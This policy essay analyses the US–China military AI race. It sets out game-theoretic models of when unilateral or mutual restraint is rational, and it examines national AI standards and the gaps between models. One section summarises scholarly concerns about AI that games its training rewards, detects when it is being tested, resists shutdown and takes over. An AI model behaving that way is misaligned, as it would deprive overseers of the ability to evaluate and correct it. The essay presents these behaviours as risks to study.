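The columnist, a researcher at the Center for Strategic Studies of China's Qiyuan Laboratory, blames Hegseth's strategy for a "reckless arms race". This mirrors the American complaint, but the columnist does not argue that China must speed up in response.

Beijing's stated policy of not pursuing an absolute advantage still allows it to try to match a rival or get somewhat ahead. The column lists several domestic AI rules but none written for the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. US intelligence agencies said in their March 2026 threat assessment that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. The drones China paraded in 2025 do not suggest restraint either.

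The premise that rivals will not restrict themselves is much more plausible for weapons than for civilian AI. *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (Business Standard, 2026), a scholar's essay first published by The Conversation, says that China introduced its first major AI regulations in 2021 and that regulation is the one area of AI where it leads the United States. China adopted those rules for its own reasons, without waiting for an American commitment.

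### Catching up after falling behind

The belief that time is short predates the Trump administration's policy. A US national commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that without action the country would probably lose its lead to China within a decade. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a summary of his proposals, describes 2025–30 as a crucial period for the United States to secure its dominance.

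Countries often catch up in a technology, so the premise needs some reason why AI would be different. The usual reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems and an early lead compounds. Suppose, for illustration, that capability is a single number that doubles every four months in both countries. A country seven months behind would always have about 30% of the leader's capability, and the absolute gap would keep growing.

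In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that growth would continue like this. They expect diminishing returns because chips, factories and electricity would limit it, so a seven-month lead would matter less each year. They also point out that a rival could start its own cycle of self-improvement. Their argument would do little to reassure a government that thought the first few months of such a lead were enough to disable its rival.

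They also argue that racing ahead helps competitors because knowledge about AI leaks to them. OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Developers can also copy a model by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic has documented over 16 million such exchanges by three Chinese companies through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

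The essay in Business Standard cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water-skier behind it. China has perhaps a tenth of America's computing power and depends on distillation to keep up, so if the United States slows down, China does too.

The comparison has limits. A Chinese developer that had caught up would have nothing left to copy but could still make progress of its own, so America would eventually lose its lead if it paused for long. Some leads are much harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because they rest on factories and on skills that nobody can download. But if America fell behind in models, it could copy its rivals too, as Meta reportedly tried to do when it set up teams to reverse-engineer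 DeepSeek's methods. Recovering a lost lead in chipmaking would be much harder.

### Which loss is worse

Suppose that a restriction lowers the chance of an AI disaster by *a* and raises the chance that a rival wins by *b*. If a disaster would cost the country *D* and a rival's victory would cost it *L*, the restriction is worth having when

*aD* > *bL*.

If disaster and losing to a rival are equally bad, a rule that lowers the chance of disaster by three percentage points is worth having if it raises the chance of losing by two points, but not if it raises it by five. A restriction in one country does nothing about disasters that a rival might cause, so the reduction in the chance of disaster stays small, which strengthens the case against acting alone.

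Hegseth holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the extent to which an AI system does what people intend. He accepts that imperfect alignment is dangerous, but he doesn't estimate the size of either risk.

Others stress how bad losing would be. Vance has said that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", a remark that Arbel and Tokson quote. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt funds, describes a world in which authoritarianism is the dominant ideology and the US military has lost its technological superiority, in SCSP's *What Does Winning Look Like?*

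Trump puts *a* close to zero. At the United Nations he compared people who warn that AI will kill everyone to those who, he said, had predicted that global warming would do so within 12 years. He also promised to be "very careful" and said law enforcement would rein AI in if necessary, so he does not treat the danger as zero.

Aschenbrenner takes the danger seriously and asks whether humanity will "manage to avoid self-destruction along the way". A reading list from Aalborg University includes one of his section headings, "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". On this view, a country that is well ahead can afford to slow down at the dangerous moment, so a restriction that used up the lead too early could make a disaster more likely.

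This is a better argument than Hegseth's or Trump's because it gives safety some weight. Anyone who makes it is also committed to using the lead for safety at some point. Hegseth says only that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and doesn't say how large a lead would be enough. Trump says the United States is ahead of China "by a lot", which is a reason for more caution in the simplest race model described earlier.

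American trade policy is also hard to reconcile with the belief that losing would be a catastrophe. By mid-2026, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 AI chips, though The Cipher Brief reports that no chips had arrived because Beijing was steering its companies towards domestic suppliers. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls depart from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Dodge and Hochberg are more consistent, since they want strict controls on everything from chips to cloud access.

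### What military AI adds

Rivals can see little of an army's AI programme. In his memo, Hegseth orders officials to accelerate projects described in a classified annex, so Chinese planners know these projects exist but not what they are. American planners are in the same position. Carlos Perez, an intelligence director at the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it has not released, and that the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

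Planners who could be wrong about a rival in either direction still lean towards the worse possibility, because underestimating the rival may lose them a war, while overestimating it wastes money. Even when a rival is holding back, secrecy makes it hard to justify the confidence needed to cooperate in a trust dilemma.

Secrecy also hides shortcuts on safety. When Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", governments and competitors could read his criticism. Someone who left a classified programme over the same problem could not legally explain why in detail. A rival would have to guess what shortcuts the programme was taking, and might relax its own standards to match ones that nobody had taken.

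Civilian limits also reduce what the armed forces can buy. Hegseth told his officials to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release and to make this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. If a law delayed public release by 90 days for testing, the deadline for military use would move from 30 to 120 days after the model was ready. Hegseth also wants models free of company policies that limit lawful military uses, so a developer's own rules count as a military handicap too.

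The military disadvantage of restricting AI comes partly from how governments write their rules. A law could let the armed forces use a model on closed networks while its public release waited for test results. Civilian and military AI are also linked in China, where The Cipher Brief describes a system that can bring civilian companies directly into military modernisation. Beijing's rules for civilian AI may therefore slow its armed forces too, unless the government exempts the work those forces need.

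Faster weapons put pressure on militaries to give up human review. Suppose a ship's crew needs 40 seconds to confirm that an approaching object is a hostile drone. The crew has time to check if drones arrive a minute after radar detects them. But if the enemy's new drones arrive in 30 seconds, the ship will be hit before the crew finishes checking, so its commander has a strong reason to let the defensive system fire by itself. The enemy then faces defences that react faster than its own operators can, so it has the same reason to remove those operators from its decisions.

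Schmidt's commission complained in 2021 that the US government still operated "at human speed, not machine speed". One project in Hegseth's memo would develop AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Arbel and Tokson expect military competition to make commanders delegate too much to machines. They see an early case in Ukraine, where both sides use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

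The pressure is strongest when a delay of seconds can decide the outcome, as in missile defence or a fight between drone swarms. It is much weaker when staff spend days choosing which buildings to bomb, because a few more minutes of checking would rarely let the enemy act first. Estes also lists human accountability as one condition for armed forces to trust AI in battle, so removing it can make a system less useful.

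### Four restraints compared with disarmament

A state that disarms gives up weapons it has or could soon have. Disarming alone is dangerous if a rival can exploit its advantage before the state can rearm. Some restrictions on AI fit this description much better than others.

**A halt to training** deprives a country of the models it would have built in the meantime. The country keeps its existing models, chips and engineers, and its armed forces can continue the slow work of adopting those models. How much it loses depends on how long the halt lasts compared with its lead. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and stops training for six. If Chinese developers keep up their pace, the lead shrinks to one month. If they progress half as fast without new American models to copy, it shrinks to four months. A year-long halt would leave the United States five months behind in the first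 case and one month ahead in the second.

The comparison with disarmament is therefore fair for a long halt but usually exaggerated for a short one. Even a few months might be decisive, though, if the halt came just before AI began to improve itself rapidly. Aschenbrenner wants a lead because it buys time for safety, and that reason would justify using the lead at that same moment.

**Testing before release** delays a model's use but hardly changes the country's underlying capability, because the developer still has the finished model and can train the next one while the tests run. Delay would do more harm with a model that finds flaws in software, because a rival with a similar model could exploit those flaws while defenders waited for theirs. A government could reduce that harm by giving defenders early access. Tests that had no deadline, or that no advanced model could pass, would have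 the same effect as a halt.

Tests that an army runs on its own systems are even less like disarmament. An army that learns in a trial that its targeting software confuses buses with missile launchers loses a few weeks but avoids relying on a bad weapon. An untested system that fails in combat can delay the army longer than the test would have, though Hegseth's memo treats such testing as an obstacle to fielding.

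A ban on a class of weapon is disarmament in the ordinary sense. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to eliminate autonomous weapons and said in September that "killer robots must have no place in our future", as Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reports. A country that renounced these weapons by itself would give up weapons that its rivals might use against it.

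How much a ban would hurt a country depends on whether it needs the same weapon to defend itself. It might stop enemy drones with jammers or guns, but if only autonomous interceptors were fast enough, the ban would leave it exposed. Dodge and Hochberg add that arms control treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons they covered, while countries that cheated kept learning. A country could avoid much of that loss by banning deployment and continuing to study defences. But the same research would make the weapon easier to build, and a suspicious rival would notice.

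**Rules for use** let a country keep the technology but forbid some applications of it. Anthropic, for example, sets two limits on military use. The one on fully autonomous weapons could lead to deaths in a fight where human approval takes too long. Its limit on mass surveillance of Americans takes away almost nothing that the armed forces would need against China, so it is less like disarmament.

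A government can also suspend its own rules for use as soon as a war starts, if it has built and tested a system that works without them. It therefore gives up little by adopting such rules alone, but a rival has little reason to rely on them.

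## The case that shared danger makes restraint rational

Several philosophers and scholars of international relations argue that losing control of AI could be at least as bad for a country as a rival building the decisive AI first, and that the winner would suffer along with everyone else. They are replying to the view that restricting AI unilaterally is like disarming unilaterally, which seems right if a rival's victory is the worst thing that can happen to a country.

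### How the winner could lose

Rendall and colleagues explain how a country could build the most powerful AI in the world and fail to control it. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Even when a system behaves well, its developers largely can't see why, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour. The most advanced systems can also often detect when somebody is testing them, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

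A superintelligence with the wrong goal might harm people without being hostile, simply by using resources they need. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it could achieve almost nothing once it was off. Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But the survey measures opinion, and a system could seek power without getting it.

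Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence must also accept that racing is extremely dangerous. The usual reason is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that other states are rational enough to know this and race for it. But a system that could overpower every other army could also overpower the army of the state that built it, so the harm from an accident would be as great as the advantage from winning.

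Katzke and Futerman think the same assumption makes an accident more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see a decisive lead coming and could copy the leader's work or sabotage it. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires a sudden jump in capability. Engineers would then have very little time to find new methods of control, and the methods that worked on weaker systems might fail.

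The argument that the shared danger would be severe is hard to reject, but the argument that it is likely is weaker. A government can consistently believe both that superintelligence would be decisive and that its own engineers could control it.

Two of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe would remain even if the engineers succeeded. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to strike first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited attack on data centres. The rival might not need to attack if its spies could steal enough research to keep up, but then the leader would gain little by racing. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they think either might take the risk if it could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

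The remaining danger is domestic. Whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. Katzke and Futerman warn that an American victory could therefore end American democracy. This gives citizens a good reason to oppose a race, but it may not deter leaders who expect to be in control.

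### Whether states face a trust dilemma

A government could accept all of this and still feel that it had to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, building looks less risky than waiting, so it builds.

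An agreement that the United States could trust would reverse the choice. If China was not building either, waiting would be nearly safe and building would still carry the 10% risk. This is why Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. Their payoffs are 10 for each state under mutual restraint, 1 for each in a mutual race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for a state that holds back alone. (Their printed table swaps the last two if one reads it in the usual way.)

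With these payoffs, restraint is better for any state that is more than about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. Their conclusion depends on how bad a mutual race would be. If a mutual race were worth 5 to each state and racing alone were worth 6, a state would have to be more than 56% confident for restraint to be better.

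The trust dilemma also depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume defensive realism, the theory that states mainly seek to survive and do not pursue dominance for its own sake. Suppose that ruin is worth 0 to a state, living securely beside its rival 1, and dominance 1 + *d*. A state that builds superintelligence alone with a 10% risk of ruin gets 0.9(1 + *d*) on average. That is more than 1 whenever *d* is above one ninth, so a government that thought dominance even 12% better than security would break the agreement. At a 50% risk, dominance would have to be worth more than twice as much as security. Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, which suggests that he wants more than security.

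### What a race costs even when AI obeys

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the racers' own view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and argue that racers have got the payoffs wrong. They list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or comparable harm:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take over.
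- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting there first.
- Rapid disruptions pile up until society cannot recover.
- Competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer control the outcome.

Making AI obey its users would prevent only one of these dangers, an AI takeover. The other four require laws, agreements and institutions, which take time and public debate to create, and a race allows little of either.

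Some racers answer that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slowing AI down also slows safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers get half as long to study systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. A racing state could compensate by hiring twice as many safety researchers, but they expect competition to pull people and computing power away from safety research. They also point out that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a system fails one.

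They also doubt that coming first would be decisive. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A lead that large is hard to build while spies can steal finished models, and in 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no leading AI company could keep out a determined major power.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, but their payoff table supports a weaker claim. In the version used to argue for racing, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, a mutual race 2, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. This makes an agreement more valuable, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a state whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back too. To produce a trust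 dilemma, they would also have to lower the value of racing alone below 3, which would be reasonable, since a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI. Without that change, their case depends on the claim that a state can influence whether its rival races, and they remain unsure what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

For most of the military AI now in use, nuclear war is a more relevant shared danger than loss of control. A drone swarm that malfunctions may kill the wrong people, but it cannot take over the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could help an attacker find missile submarines and mobile launchers, and that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems very quickly. A country that feared, even mistakenly, losing its nuclear weapons in this way might keep them ready to fire immediately, which would make a launch on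 a false alarm more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that reliable AI advice might also prevent mistakes, so the overall effect on nuclear risk is uncertain.

### How bad a disaster has to be

None of these arguments establishes how much danger it takes to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to calculate that threshold in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Dung, one of its seven authors, also co-wrote Rendall and colleagues' paper, so the three papers are not independent support for the same view. Two other authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

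Two states each choose to pause, which in the model means taking every precaution, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of disaster if the racing state finishes first. Four other quantities matter:

- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and watching the rival win safely is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is what both states suffer in a disaster, whoever caused it. Their payoff is then −*C*.
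- The capability gap is the leader's head start.
- Uncertainty, *σ*, determines how much luck affects who finishes first.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race treats a disaster as no worse than total defeat, but here it can be much worse. If *C* is 2 and the winner takes everything, a disaster is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it.

Take two equal rivals and set *σ* at 0.1. By skipping precautions, a state that races alone gains 0.15 on its rival, so its chance of finishing first is

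*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.15/0.1)) ≈ 0.82.

The table shows what follows for one state. The last column gives its average payoff when *W* is 1 and *C* is 5.

| What the states do | Chance of finishing first | Chance of disaster | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Only this state races | 82% | 12.3% | 0.08 |
| Only the rival races | 18% | 12.3% | −0.43 |
| Both race | 50% | 15% | −0.33 |

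Suppose first that the rival pauses. If this state races, its chance of finishing first rises by *q* − ½, which is worth (*q* − ½)*W*. But it also creates a disaster with probability 0.15*q*, and each disaster costs it 1 + *C*, because it loses a win worth 1 and suffers *C* instead. Pausing is at least as good when

0.15*q*(1 + *C*) ≥ (*q* − ½)*W*.

This has the same form as the condition in Abraham and colleagues' model, which also involves a trade-off between an extra chance of winning and a shared loss. Substituting the numbers gives *C* ≥ 2.59*W* − 1.

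Now suppose that the rival races. By pausing, this state gives up the same *q* − ½ chance of finishing first, which is worth slightly less because any winner in those cases runs a 15% risk. In return it avoids disaster only in the cases where it still wins, which have a probability of 1 − *q*. Pausing is at least as good when

0.15(1 − *q*)(1 + *C*) ≥ 0.85(*q* − ½)*W*,

which works out at *C* ≥ 9.86*W* − 1. Some intermediate lines in the paper's appendix contain misprints, but its final formulas give the same results:

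| Winner's advantage | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races | Range in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | *C* above 0.04 | *C* above 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 | 5.1 |
| 1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 | 7.3 |

The thresholds are far apart because a state gives up nearly the same amount by pausing whether or not its rival pauses, but gains much less safety if the rival races. Pausing removes a 12.3% chance of disaster if the rival also pauses, but only lowers the chance from 15% to 12.3% if the rival races, since the reckless rival usually finishes first.

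When the winner takes everything, the states face a prisoner's dilemma if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint is stable but a state that restrains itself alone does worse than if it raced. Above 8.9 a state does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. In this model, people who disagree about which game describes the race mostly disagree about how bad a disaster would be compared with defeat.

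Military stakes increase the winner's advantage, which raises both thresholds and widens the range between them. A government that puts *C* at 7 would pause alone if the winner's advantage were 0.7, but if the advantage were 1, it would pause only if it expected its rival to do so. A government that puts *C* at 1.2 would keep a mutual pause with an advantage of 0.7 and break it with an advantage of 1. Military AI thus makes a state's restraint harder to achieve and more dependent on what its rival does.

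A mutual pause also needs less trust as *C* rises. By the same formulas, when the winner takes everything and *C* is 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will. When *C* is 5, it needs to be only 20% confident. So governments that took the danger more seriously could accept weaker verification.

### When one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, a mutual race is the only stable outcome. In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. In Safe Harmony, only a mutual pause is stable. Equal rivals can be in any of these three worlds. In the fourth, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which requires a large enough gap between the two.

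Suppose that the leader is 0.2 ahead, more than the 0.15 a rival can make up by skipping precautions, and that the winner still takes everything. The laggard has a 12% chance of finishing first if both pause and a 38% chance if it races alone. Once *C* is above 1.4, the leader is better off pausing even if the laggard races. The laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6. Above that, it is better off pausing too, and a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. Between equal rivals, a mutual pause becomes the only stable outcome only when *C* reaches 8.9. A clear lead can thus make restraint easier, because the leader has reason to pause without waiting for the laggard.

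All these thresholds are illustrative. The thresholds for equal rivals, 1.6 and 8.9, fall to 0.8 and 2.2 if *σ* is 0.2 and rise to 2.2 and 53 if it is 0.05. Nobody can measure *σ*, or therefore say whether pausing alone would ever be in a real state's interest. The 15% risk is also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control, but those figures do not yield 15% or any other particular number.

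In the model, two states that "pause" are still building superintelligence, slowly and safely, until one of them wins, and each has an even chance. Katzke and Futerman instead have in mind a ban, under which both sides agree not to build it. A state that feared a rival's safe victory might prefer the ban, while a state that wanted the benefits of superintelligence might prefer the slow race.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two companies that can change speed at any moment, rather than choosing once. Each company's speed can range from 0, a complete stop, to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the leading company's AI stays within what that knowledge can handle. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies'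 profits.

Each company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate *β*. In the simplest version, the rate at which disasters occur is the same everywhere beyond the safety line. Call it *λ*. There are three cases:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. Either would do better to race.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing forever and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria.
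- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Racing instead of keeping pace with safety adds 1 − *g* to a company's speed. When both race, each gains only *α* − *β* per unit of progress, because the other's progress cancels part of the benefit. A company that slows down against a racing rival gives up the full *α*, so the danger must be greater to make slowing down worthwhile.

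In the middle case, whether a leader slows down depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leading company has just reached the safety line. If it expects the rival to slow down too once they are level, it keeps to a safe pace and lets the rival catch up. If it expects the rival to race forever, slowing down until the rival draws level is worth 0.3396 for each unit of its current profits, while racing is worth 0.3448, so it races even though the danger is the same.

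A leader that is already beyond the safety line may stop and wait for safety to catch up. If it is too far beyond, it keeps racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and bearing too much risk in the meantime. In some cases its best plan is to race a little further before stopping. The company behind always races until it draws level with the leader, but this adds no danger, because only the leader's AI determines the risk.

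Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The most useful result for states is that a leader can reduce the danger immediately by pausing, without waiting for its rival to agree. This holds only if the leader is actually ahead and the laggard's AI is not itself dangerous, as it might be if the laggard takes fewer precautions.

The middle range is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it grows with the harm that each side suffers from the other's progress, and that harm may be large for rival armies. In both this model and Roussel and colleagues', fiercer rivalry therefore leaves more situations in which restraint depends on what each side expects of the other.

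Other features of the model fit states less well. A company that loses a race loses profits, but a state may fear for its survival and accept far more risk to avoid defeat. In the model, safety knowledge advances at the same speed however fast the companies go, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to draw effort away from safety.

### The racers' replies

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, quotes a defence of racing by Hunter Ash, who argues that AI offers nothing like nuclear deterrence because a country that loses the race cannot build its own superintelligence in retaliation after the winner strikes. He also thinks a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. The essay rejects his conclusion that there is no way out. If he is right about retaliation, the winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model is close to 1. This raises the thresholds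 for restraint, but the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if losing control would not be much worse than losing the race.

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine.

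A government that sees very little danger might prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, which would make its situation a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In the online race game that Fernández Domingos and Han ran, a single round was a deadlock, and mutual caution had the higher payoff over the whole game only when the maximum risk of a setback was above about 13%. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

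Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite the 2023 declaration in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, the safety institutes that several governments then founded, and a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity. This is evidence that governments have taken up the subject, but it doesn't show that any of them considers a disaster several times worse than defeat. Vance's Paris speech and Hegseth's strategy memo are evidence to the contrary.

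Rivals may also disagree about the danger, which Roussel and colleagues leave to later work. As in Abraham and colleagues' model, one government that sees little danger is enough to start a race. A mistake about the other side's view could also start one. Suppose the winner takes everything and Washington and Beijing both put *C* at 5, so each would keep a mutual pause. If Washington was nearly certain that Beijing put *C* at 1, it would expect Beijing to race and would race too. Talks could correct such a mistake even without producing a treaty, if each side had some reason to believe what the other said about the danger.

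The hardest objection to answer is that a state cannot check what its rival is doing. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but if they see too much, they learn secrets that make the state easier to attack. The problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when the technology is widespread in both the armed forces and the economy. General-purpose AI has both features, and Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

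Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to monitor. It would need enormous data centres visible to satellites, and until it succeeded neither the armed forces nor the economy would depend on it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could add further checks. But companies also use very large data centres to train commercial models, so seeing one does not reveal what its owner is building. They also note that verification would become harder if developers learned to train across many sites or with far less computing power.

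Fudenberg and Koh show that secrecy can make a safe pace harder to sustain. In one version of their model, a company sees its rival's progress only after a delay. When the danger is moderate, a safe pace can last only if the delay is short enough, because a company that cheats uses the delay to build a lead that it keeps after being caught. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the cheating company gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress. If the danger is great enough, a safe pace can last however long the delay is.

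Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models. A defence ministry would find this much harder to accept, because its rivals may not see some of its systems until it uses them.

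## The case that national standards cost a country little

A country needs no treaty and no inspectors to adopt AI standards that hardly slow it down. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that well-designed standards are like this. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the opposing belief, that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any near-term safety rule. He says it depends on three assumptions:

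1. A burst of speed gained by dropping rules becomes a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase.
2. Rules slow development enough to matter.
3. Getting there first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of rushed deployment.

Abiri attacks all three, though he would only need to refute one.

### What a country would be racing for

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, objects to the phrase "AI arms race". He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon like a missile or a tank. Countries gain power from such a technology by using it throughout their economies. From 1830 to 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7% in Russia, which lagged behind.

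These figures suggest that a short delay costs little. Output that doubles in 60 years grows by about 1.2% a year, so a country that started six months late would end up about 0.6% poorer. Russia fell far behind because it grew by only about 0.1% a year for six decades. By the same reasoning, a rule that delays each new AI model by a few weeks costs much less than one that discourages hospitals and factories from using AI at all. AI may spread faster than steam power did, which would make any delay more expensive, but slower adoption over many years would still cost more than a single late start.

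For much ordinary work, buyers don't need the newest model. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), relaying Bloomberg Businessweek, describes a test in which seven American and Chinese models built a website for an imaginary coffee seller. Most produced a fully working site. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $4.08 with Qwen 3.7 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

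Arbel and Tokson deny that there is an AI race to win. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but military AI has no such endpoint, because rivals keep copying and overtaking one another. They argue that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think officials who want that should say so. Otherwise, an American lead in AI is worth having in the same way as a lead in any other industry, and the government should weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as it does for drugs and cars.

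None of this would reassure a government that feared a rival might use a brief lead to disable it, so the length and size of a lead still matter.

### Two gaps between AI models

Washington can use the gap between the best American and Chinese models to estimate how soon its main rival will have a given capability. To estimate how soon criminals and smaller states will have it too, Washington can use the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

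On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found similar gaps. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, although it looked only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched an American model from the previous December. On cyber tasks it matched one from February, a gap of about four months.

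CAISI treats models as students who sit the same exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*)).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and compares when American and Chinese models reached a given ability.

Other people think the gap has almost closed. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in one ranking of website coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that British and American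 government testers found Kimi K3 significantly worse than the latest American models at cyber tasks. Those results are better evidence about military power than a ranking of website coding. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that American export controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the gap to nine months.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. These figures compare test scores, which bunch together when a test is too easy. In CAISI's spring tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 6 points on a set of science questions, where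 both scored at least 90%, and by 34 points on a test of rewriting software in another programming language.

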